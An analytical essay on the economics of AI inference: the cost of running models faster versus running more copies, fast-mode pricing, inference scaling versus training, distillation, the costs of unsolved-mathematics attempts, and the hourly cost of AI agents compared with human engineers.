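*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In it, Dean analyses the choice an imagined company faces in 2027 between running its model faster and running more copies of it. The company has designed its own inference chip, which costs $600,000, stores 17.8 trillion bytes and reads 720 trillion bytes a second. Its model has 10 trillion weights of half a byte each, or 5 trillion bytes. Each copy's context of 20,000 tokens takes up another 25 billion bytes.

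Suppose the company has 1,000 of these chips. To run as many copies as possible, it puts the whole model on every chip and fills the remaining memory with the contexts of 440 copies. Each chip reads 16 trillion bytes to produce one token for each of its copies, and it can do this 45 times a second. The company can therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

To make the copies as fast as it reasonably can, the company spreads the model over groups of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group. A group reads 5.3 trillion bytes per round, but its ten chips read ten times as fast as one, so it completes about 1,350 rounds a second. The company now has 1,000 copies, each producing about 1,350 tokens a second.

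In the fast arrangement, each copy runs 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, so each token costs about 15 times as much. Output falls because only ten copies share each reading of the weights, compared with 440 in the slow arrangement. The chips cost $600 million either way, or about $1,400 per slow copy and $600,000 per fast copy.

These are the extremes, and the choices between them are much more attractive. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean projects 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, or 75,000 copies per thousand chips. Groups of four chips with 300 copies each would give this result:

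| Chips per group | Copies per group | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million | 1 |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | 15 |

Making an AI five times faster raises the cost per token by only 15%, because 300 copies still share each reading of the model's weights. Speeding it up a further sixfold multiplies the cost per token by 13.

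All of this assumes that the chips exchange results without delay. Erdil's figures suggest that delays would slow the model considerably, though Dean is fairly confident that they wouldn't change the estimates much. At 1,350 tokens a second, the model has 0.74 milliseconds for each token. Dean gives it 250 layers, which leaves about 3 microseconds per layer, and the chips need all of that for reading. On H100s, a single exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and a standard layer needs four. The exchanges alone would take 6.8 milliseconds per token and keep the model below 150 tokens a second, so even the arrangement with groups of four would fall well short of 230. The fast copies in the forecast depend on much quicker connections than the H100's, on designs that need fewer exchanges, or on having a small model guess many tokens ahead. If none of these is good enough, a 30-fold increase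 in speed will cost more than 15 times as much per token, or will be impossible.

The cost of speed would be different for the emulated human minds, or "ems", that run the future economy in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range. Within that range, an em that runs ten times as fast would cost about ten times as much per hour of ordinary time but also do ten times as much thinking, so a given amount of thought would cost about the same at any speed. He expects typical ems to run about a thousand times as fast as people.

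If speed had no effect on the cost of thought, owners would have little reason to run slow ems. With Dean's chips, a copy that is 30 times as fast takes up 440 times as much hardware. The difference probably comes from batching. Copies of a language model use the same weights, so one read of the weights can serve many copies, but running the copies fast gives up most of that saving. Each em would have its own brain, so ems would have much less to share.

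### What companies charge for speed

In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that it ran 2.5 times as fast at six times the normal price. VentureBeat gives the same price for the next version, Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) dates the release of Opus 4.8 to 28 May. Anthropic announced that fast mode for this version was three times cheaper than before and still 2.5 times as fast as normal.

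The ratio has stayed the same since then. Anthropic charges twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed on both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the more capable model it released in November 2026.

| Model | Standard price per million tokens, input / output | Fast mode, input / output | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | 2 |
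| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 | 2 |

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the price of fast-mode output fell by a factor of three per token, but only about 2.3 per page. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, models from Opus 4.7 on split text into smaller pieces, so the same text comes to about 30% more tokens.

Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* describes the product as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in ability. Fast mode makes the model write faster but does little to shorten the wait before the first token. Customers have a separate usage limit for it.

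Anthropic publishes what it charges for each mode but not what either costs to run, so the fall from six times the standard price to twice may reflect better software, newer chips or a smaller profit. The early price may also have been high partly to limit demand while fast capacity was scarce. We can conclude only that, in 2026, a customer could buy a 2.5-fold increase in speed for twice the price. This is a small part of the range that Dean considers, and his figures suggest that moderate increases in speed are cheap compared with larger ones.

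Fast mode is worth buying when the time it saves is worth more than the extra charge. Suppose a task needs a million output tokens and the model normally writes 50 a second. The writing takes about 5.6 hours at normal speed and 2.2 hours in fast mode. At the February price, fast mode adds $125 to the output bill, or about $38 for each hour saved. At the Opus 5.5 price, it adds $20, or $6 for each hour saved. The actual extra charges would be higher, because agents also read a lot of text, which also costs more in fast mode.

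Even $38 an hour may be a bargain if a well-paid engineer is waiting for the answer, but $6 may be a waste if the task runs overnight. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommended fast mode for live debugging and other urgent work, and standard mode for long autonomous runs. This advice suggests that speed isn't worth the same to everyone. If Erdil's cube rule applied to everyone, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast would be worth almost 16 times as much, and nearly every customer should have bought fast mode even at the February price.

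Chips designed for inference can be faster still. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) announced that Cerebras chips were running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers. Cerebras, where Er works, says this is five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode, though the company has an interest in favourable comparisons. The speed is more than half of what Dean projects for his fastest copies, but OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its model, which may be much smaller than the one Dean has in mind.

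A Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps its memory beside its arithmetic units. Dean lists the current version as reading 21,000 trillion bytes a second, thousands of times as fast as an H100. It stores only 44 billion bytes, about half as much as an H100, and he puts its price at $2 million to $3 million. A model with a trillion weights of half a byte each would need at least 12 of these chips, costing $24 million to $36 million, not counting memory for contexts. That is affordable if many customers keep the chips busy, but expensive for running a few copies.

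Even memory this fast doesn't raise speed in proportion. Chips from Groq, another maker of inference hardware, read their memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, but Erdil found that they generally ran the same models only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips, close to what his cube-root rule predicts.

### From tokens per second to hours of work

A model that writes faster than a person thinks can still take longer to finish a job, because it may need many more tokens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the standard speed of Claude Opus 5 as 52.8 tokens a second, about five times the pace of human thought. In METR's tests, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour. At several speeds, the writing alone would take:

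| Tokens a second | Task that needs 100,000 tokens | Task that needs 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (standard) | 33 minutes | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| 125 (fast mode) | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 750 (Cerebras chips) | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |

At 50 tokens a second, the AI works nearly twice as fast as the person on the first task but less than a fifth as fast on the second. On the second task, the AI would still be slower than the person in fast mode, but the Cerebras service would be fast enough for it to catch up.

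**working speed = 3,600 × tokens per second / tokens per human hour**

A working speed of 1 means the AI takes as long as a skilled person. The formula shows that halving the number of tokens a task needs speeds up the work as much as doubling the model's serial speed. Using fewer tokens also makes the model cheaper to run, while increasing its serial speed usually makes it more expensive. A developer who wants quicker results may therefore gain more from training the model to reason briefly than from buying faster chips.

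We can't compare two models' working speeds by tokens per second alone. Opus 4.7 and later models write about 30% more tokens than their predecessors for the same text, so they have to produce tokens about 30% faster to write a page in the same time.

The formula counts only the time spent writing. An agent also waits while it reads documents, runs programs and loads web pages, and faster writing doesn't shorten these waits. If an agent writes for 40 minutes and waits for 20, fast mode cuts the writing to 16 minutes, so the whole job takes 36 minutes, only 1.7 times as fast. At 15 times the normal writing speed, the writing takes less than 3 minutes, but the job still takes almost 23. Whether quicker tasks shorten a whole project depends on its other steps, such as experiments and human decisions.

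Published completion times for the agents of 2026 come mostly from the companies that sell them. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports an example from Anthropic in which more than 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. If 1,000 agents had worked without a break, they would have done 8,000 days of work, which would take a single agent about 22 years. Fast mode would reduce that to about nine years at best, so the short completion time came mainly from the number of copies.

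The other example is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. Anthropic says the model completed it in 30 hours. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce 5.4 million tokens in that time, but many copies may have worked on the proof together. To work out the model's speed from the 30 hours, we would need to know how many copies took part and how long skilled people would have taken.

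*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's standard mode is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1's, and that its price per token is 20% lower. Running a given model faster on the same chips raises the cost per token, but a new model or better software can both increase speed and lower that cost.

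## Does superhuman ability have to be paid for at every use?

An AI's owner can run many copies of it or run them fast, and can also try to make it more capable than any person. That capability can come from training, which the developer pays for once, or from inference scaling, which adds to the cost of every task.

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote the Forethought essay on inference scaling, explained the difference in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord compared it to putting an employee through school and university, and compared inference scaling to giving the employee longer to do the job.

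### Three kinds of superhuman ability

An AI can be superhuman by doing a human task better than people, as Go programs have done for years. It can also combine expertise that no one person has. A researcher may need a decade to master one field, while a model can draw on law, chemistry and statistics in the same answer. Finally, it may do things no human can do, which is what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence.

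Breadth of expertise comes mostly from training, because the model learns its many fields before anyone uses it. Developers can improve performance on tasks that people can do by using more training, more inference or both. Tasks that nobody can do tend to need a great deal of both.

The three also have different limits on price. An AI that does bookkeeping better than people competes with good bookkeepers, so their pay limits its price. One that combines three fields competes with a team of three specialists, so it could cost three times as much as one of them and still be worth using. If nobody can do the task, there is no wage to compare the AI's price with.

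### Ord's cost model

Ord estimates the total computation that a model uses over its lifetime as

**C = ND + post-training + dNI**

*N* is the number of weights in the model, *D* the number of tokens in its training text, *d* the number of times people use it, and *I* the number of tokens it generates at each use. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pre-training, such as teaching it to follow instructions. The formula leaves out constants, although a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use.

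The standard way to use ten times as much computation in pre-training is to increase the number of weights and the amount of training data by the same factor, √10, or about 3.2. A model with 3.2 times as many weights needs 3.2 times as much computation for each token it writes. Even ability gained through training therefore raises the cost of every use, in this case to about three times what it was.

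To estimate the cost of buying the same improvement with inference, Ord uses a rule of thumb:

**effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference**

Ten times as much inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, or about a fivefold increase. Matching a tenfold increase in pre-training therefore takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, orders of magnitude more inference, which is a factor of about 27. Each use then costs about 27 times as much as before, compared with three times as much if the developer had trained a larger model.

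Which method is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the model. For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests rough values of a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these values and no post-training, the formula gives the following totals, in multiples of the original pre-training run:

| Number of uses | Original model | Improved by training | Improved by inference |
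|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 billion | 2 | 13.2 | 27.8 |
| 100 billion | 11 | 41.6 | 269 |

The two methods cost the same at about 4 billion uses, or about 11 billion once the missing constants are included. ChatGPT sends around 4 billion messages a day, according to the estimate used by Denain and colleagues, so a service of that size would break even within three days. A developer with that many users should train the ability into the model if it can.

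For a few hard problems, extra inference is far cheaper than training a larger model. Ord points out that someone with a single question could have the model write trillions of tokens, as many as it read in training, before the total bill changed much. A mathematician can also use 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a deep problem and the normal amount on everything else, whereas a larger model costs more to run even on easy questions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found in experiments that extra inference was the better use of computation when questions were fairly easy for the model or when it had few of them to answer.

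### How far to trust the factor of 27

Ord's 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1. He took that range from Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with board games and from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 survey of techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives an example at the bottom of this range, in which up to 100 times as much inference is worth 10 times as much training.

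In a newer test, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's rule almost exactly. But 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so on the paper's own numbers, making up for less training took less extra inference than the rule suggests.

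| Value of a tenfold rise in inference, in orders of pre-training | Cost per use if bought by inference | Compared with buying it by training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low end of Ord's range) | 100 times as much | 32 times |
| 0.7 (Ord's rule) | 27 times | 8.5 times |
| 0.86 (Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) | 14 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 (high end of Ord's range) | 10 times | 3.2 times |

Inference costs more per use at every exchange rate in the range, but how much more is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the uncertainty grows with larger improvements. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord considered a gain equivalent to 10,000 times the pre-training. He rounded the exchange rate to 1, so an AI that would have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour. With his own figure of 0.7, it would cost about $500,000 an hour.

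The rule probably can't be applied over such a large range. According to *GATE*'s summary of Villalobos and Atkinson, most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of computation between training and inference. Epoch AI says the trade often works over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside that range. The factor of 27 is a reasonable estimate for one step of improvement, but multiplying it by itself four times isn't justified.

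The two ways of paying are also less separate than the formula implies. Much recent training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Ord argues that this mainly lets models make good use of longer outputs. If so, the developer pays for the training once, but users must still pay for long outputs to benefit from it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts this but disputes how bad the trade-off is. Ord compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replies that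 the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods can more than double the slope for reinforcement learning. It also expects the burden of paying for each use to be temporary, because the price of a given ability falls quickly.

### Where extra inference helps

To measure the effect of larger token budgets, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models could keep submitting new answers until they ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves.

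| Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
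| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have two explanations. On the software tasks, the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, so most of the benefit comes at budgets smaller than those in the table. On HealthBench, the models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and giving them over 600 times as many added almost nothing. The mathematics result is encouraging, but it is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

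AISI concludes that extra computation helps most where a model can check its work, for instance by running a program. In its experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a customer, who has to know which answer to use, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

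Newer models gain more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors, which mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Newer models also solved harder tasks, and on most benchmarks they solved the tasks within their reach more reliably.

AISI found the same pattern in cybersecurity, where it measured each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds four times out of five. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. The best models gained many more hours, but their proportional gain was only slightly larger, at sevenfold compared with sixfold.

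Some of this extra computation goes into carrying out the many steps of a long task, not into making the model more capable. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model used to solve a task rose with the time the task takes a skilled person. AISI fits this relationship with a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, though its round figures rise faster than that: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. An AI that does a month of human work will therefore use many tokens even if none of the steps is difficult.

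Larger token budgets can't fully replace training. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every half-year period he examined, although newer models could usually use more tokens before this happened. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. He compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which was trained with nine times as much computation. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark. Training and inference therefore often work best together on hard problems, because a better-trained model has more to gain from thinking longer.

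### Distillation and AlphaGo Zero

A developer can sometimes use expensive inference to train a model that needs less of it. GovAI calls this scaling inference during training, as opposed to at deployment. The developer has a model work on problems at great length, keeps the good answers, and trains a model to produce them directly, a step called distillation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a good answer costs $5 with long reasoning and 5 cents from a distilled model. Generating a million answers to train on costs $5 million, and the training costs another $1 million. The developer saves $4.95 on each later use, so it recovers the $6 million after about 1.2 million uses.

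Google DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its neural network looked at a position and estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The network could choose a move on its own, by something like intuition, but the program played better when it also searched through possible moves and replies, running the network thousands of times before each move.

DeepMind had the searching program play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the games' results. The improved network made better guesses without any search and guided the next round of search better, which produced stronger games to learn from. DeepMind repeated the cycle for 40 days and 29 million games, until the network could learn nothing more from the search.

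With search, the final program had an Elo rating of 5,185. (A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is favored to win by about ten to one.) The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, and AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Training therefore replaced a large computation at every move with a one-time computation, but only up to professional strength. The 2,130 points above that, including all of the program's superhuman ability, still required search at every move. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that distillation can make human-level ability available with little computation per use, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for superhuman ability.

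Developers already use part of this method with language models. According to Epoch AI, developers train smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, and train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check which answers are correct, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. In fields such as law or history, a developer has no such check and may train the new model on the old one's mistakes.

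Another difficulty is that many tasks require a long series of steps. Even an expert has to write a large program part by part, although an experienced player can see a good move at a glance. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into the computation behind a single token. It also suspects that models below some minimum size can't have strong general abilities however well they are taught, and finds heavily distilled models more brittle. Ord himself doubts whether repeated cycles of the AlphaGo Zero kind would work for language models. The models might stop improving early, or each cycle might need a larger network, which would raise the cost per use again.

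Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that AI companies were running such cycles. Developers now train small models on much more text than would minimize training cost, which makes the models cheaper to run, and the cost of generating reasoning has fallen steeply. Repeated distillation needs these conditions, but they would also suit a company that only wanted to serve its customers at lower cost.

### Tasks with no human price

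Ord gives an extreme case of paying too much for human-level ability. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. He thinks a person would have solved it for less than $5. No customer would have paid for the result, however impressive it was as research, because a person was cheaper.

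When no person can do the task, there is no cheaper worker. The buyer has to ask what the result is worth and how likely the AI is to produce it. An attempt is worth making if

**chance of success × value of the result > cost of the attempt**

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of finding a battery design that would earn its owner $50 million. It is worth spending up to $500,000 on the attempt, which may be thousands of times what an engineer would earn in the same hours. The design has to be found only once, so the owner can keep using it at no further cost, even if the next design costs just as much to find.

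Unsolved mathematics is a rare case where outsiders have published the cost of every attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test drawn from the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered important and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

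Four models solved nothing. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one statement for $218 in 15 hours and proving another for $247 in 16 hours. These successes cost around $15 per hour of work, which looks cheap next to a mathematician's salary but leaves out the 66 failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the test, Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, which they suggest may be modest for an important open problem.

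Their estimate still holds after correcting for a pricing error. Epoch AI's software had calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, which were about half the true ones, so each failed attempt really cost about $550 and the whole run must have cost about $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it cost $405. Counting that solution, the run cost about $12,000 per solution.

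Further spending brought smaller returns. Epoch AI made more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra reportedly solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, for over $220,000. That is at least $44,000 per problem solved. This average overstates the cost of a new solution because some of the money went on solving the same problems again. For example, Astra disproved one statement in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271. But 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions. For those problems, a few more attempts by the same model were no substitute for a better model or a much larger budget.

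By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of problems solved by anyone had risen to 17, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Most of the problems that Astra failed to solve in Epoch AI's tests remained open, but AI could evidently solve some of them. OpenAI worked outside the test's fixed budget, so we can't infer from its successes how the price of a solution changed.

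It is debatable whether Astra did something that no person could do. One of the statements it disproved dates from 1931, and mathematicians had worked on it for decades. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change in known methods that everyone had missed, and they describe one of Astra's arguments as elementary. Some of the solutions may have come from combining existing knowledge unusually well. Either way, nobody was offering a solution at any wage, so a buyer in August 2026 would have had to judge the cost by what a solution was worth.

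The buyer must also be able to tell whether the result is right. For the Erdős problems, Lean checked the proofs automatically, but this required extra work from the AI. When another OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite. Most fields have no comparable automatic check. A proposed drug needs trials and a new economic policy needs years of observation, and either can cost far more than the computation that produced the idea.

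## What does an hour of AI work cost compared with a person's?

Estimates from 2025 put the cost of an AI doing an hour's worth of a software engineer's work at anywhere from 40 cents to $350. An engineer costs perhaps $120 an hour, so the estimates range from 1/300 of the engineer's cost to nearly three times as much. Much of the gap comes from differences in how people calculate the AI's cost.

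The simplest estimate, from Epoch AI, starts with the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used on each of METR's one-hour tasks. At $10 per million output tokens, that costs $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI compares this with $50 to $100 for an engineer, so the AI costs 1% to 20% as much. The estimate covers only the tokens for one attempt, not failed attempts or the time a person spends checking the result.

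### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Even if AI work is cheap today, its cost could be rising. Toby Ord points out that in the seven years to 2025, the largest models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Time horizons also grew over this period, and some of that growth may have come from spending more on each task. If spending grew faster than time horizons, the best AI systems became less competitive with people on cost even as they became more capable.

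In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated the hourly cost of AI work from a chart that METR had released with its evaluation of GPT-5. For each model, the chart plots the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) against the cost of the tokens it uses. Ord divided the cost at each point by the time horizon. For example, a model that reaches a two-hour horizon at a cost of $20 has an hourly cost of $10.

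People's costs rise in proportion to the length of the task, because eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. An AI's time horizon at first grows faster than its spending, then more slowly, and finally hardly at all. Ord marked two points on each model's curve:

- **The sweet spot** is where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to this point, 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it by less.
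- **The saturation point** is where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord wanted a marker for the start of the plateau and admits that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 0.11 |
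| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | 1 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 2.9 |
| Human engineer | Lowest cost | $120 | 1 |

Cost rises steeply as tasks approach the limit of what GPT-5 can do. The total cost goes from about $10 for a 45-minute task to about $240 for a two-hour task, which is less than three times as long.

Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, AI will be able to do a task of a given length some time before anyone can afford to use it for that, and the delay will grow.

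He lists several weaknesses in the analysis. The chart covers only a few models. OpenAI's models have the highest costs, but METR seems to have estimated their prices from those of the older o1, so the true costs may be several times lower. In a later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller. Some models also give their answers only when their budget has almost run out, which makes it hard to tell where the plateau begins.

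Ord also compared cost with time horizon, not with release date, so his charts can't show directly that costs rose over time. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the two models' lowest hourly costs were the same.

### Redwood Research's objection

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed Ord's calculation in a 2026 reply. Its objection concerns what he divided by what:

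1. METR calculates a time horizon from a model's results on a whole set of tasks, some far longer than the horizon itself.
2. The budget has to be large enough for the longest of these tasks.
3. A task near the model's time horizon is shorter and usually takes much less than the full budget.
4. Ord divided the full budget by the time horizon, so he charged a medium-length task for what a long one needs.

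METR's budgets show how this could happen. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein said that recent models had a limit of about 8 million tokens, which would cost at most $80 at GPT-5's output price. Dividing $80 by a two-hour horizon gives $40 an hour. But suppose the model uses the whole $80 only on 16-hour tasks and finishes a two-hour task for $4. The two-hour task would then cost $2 an hour, so the $40 estimate would be 20 times too high.

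Redwood put the actual overstatement at 9 to 64 times. If the same factors applied to GPT-5 and o3, GPT-5's hourly cost would fall from $120 to between $2 and $13, close to Epoch AI's range, and o3's would fall from $350 to between $5 and $39.

Redwood also found that successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, or $3.60 for an hour of human work that costs $120. This percentage had not risen as models improved.

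The 3% figure leaves out the cost of failed runs. At the 50% horizon, the agent fails once on average for every success. If a failure costs as much as a success, each success costs 6% of what a person would cost. But a stuck agent may keep running until its budget runs out, and if failures cost ten times as much as successes, the total rises to 33%. Some of the prices were also estimates, and if the true prices were three times as high, the 33% would become 99%. The AI would still be cheaper than a person with either problem alone, but both together could remove its advantage.

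A second test by Redwood avoids most of this difficulty. Redwood capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, and time horizons still doubled about every three months. A failed run can't cost more than the cap, so even at a 50% success rate, each success costs on average at most 1/16 of what a person would, including the cost of failures. That doubling time is no slower than the four months that Rein gave, with low confidence, for models with METR's usual budgets. If the growth in time horizons had depended on spending an ever larger share of the human wage, the cap should have slowed it.

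Redwood has the better evidence on the trend up to early 2026. Ord may still be right that each model becomes expensive near its limit, since most of a model's work may be cheap while the last small gain costs a great deal. Rein's account is consistent with both views. He said that METR's longer tasks cost at least ten times less with an AI than with a qualified person, but he expects very long tasks to become expensive.

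### How failure raises the cost

An AI needs more attempts per success on longer tasks, and how fast that number grows depends on how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then halves with every additional *h* hours, where *h* is its 50% time horizon. For a task of *t* hours, the agent needs an average of 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts. If each attempt costs *c* dollars per hour of human work, then

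**cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)**

Suppose an attempt costs $3 per human hour, close to Redwood's figure, and the time horizon is four hours. A 4-hour task takes two attempts on average and costs $6 per human hour. A 16-hour task takes 16 attempts and costs $48 per human hour, and a 24-hour task takes 64 attempts and costs $192. The AI becomes more expensive than an engineer paid $120 an hour when tasks are longer than about 21 hours.

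Under this formula, lower prices help little with long tasks. Halving the price of an attempt moves the break-even point from 21 hours to 25, while doubling the time horizon moves it to 43.

Ord's formula probably makes long tasks look too expensive. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. The success rate is then 2 to the power of −(*t*/*h*)^*k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, as in Ord's formula, and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate.

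METR itself fits a log-logistic curve, with a success rate of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). This fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, although Ord thinks the Weibull is more plausible on general grounds. With *k* = 0.6 and an illustrative *β* of 0.8, the three curves give these success rates and costs per human hour for the same AI:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
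|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84%, $3.60 | 74%, $4.10 | 75%, $4 |
| 4 hours | 50%, $6 | 50%, $6 | 50%, $6 |
| 16 hours | 6%, $48 | 20%, $15 | 25%, $12 |
| 24 hours | 1.6%, $192 | 13%, $23 | 19%, $16 |
| 40 hours | 0.1%, $3,072 | 6%, $47 | 14%, $22 |
| Break-even with a $120 engineer | 21 hours | 65 hours | 390 hours |

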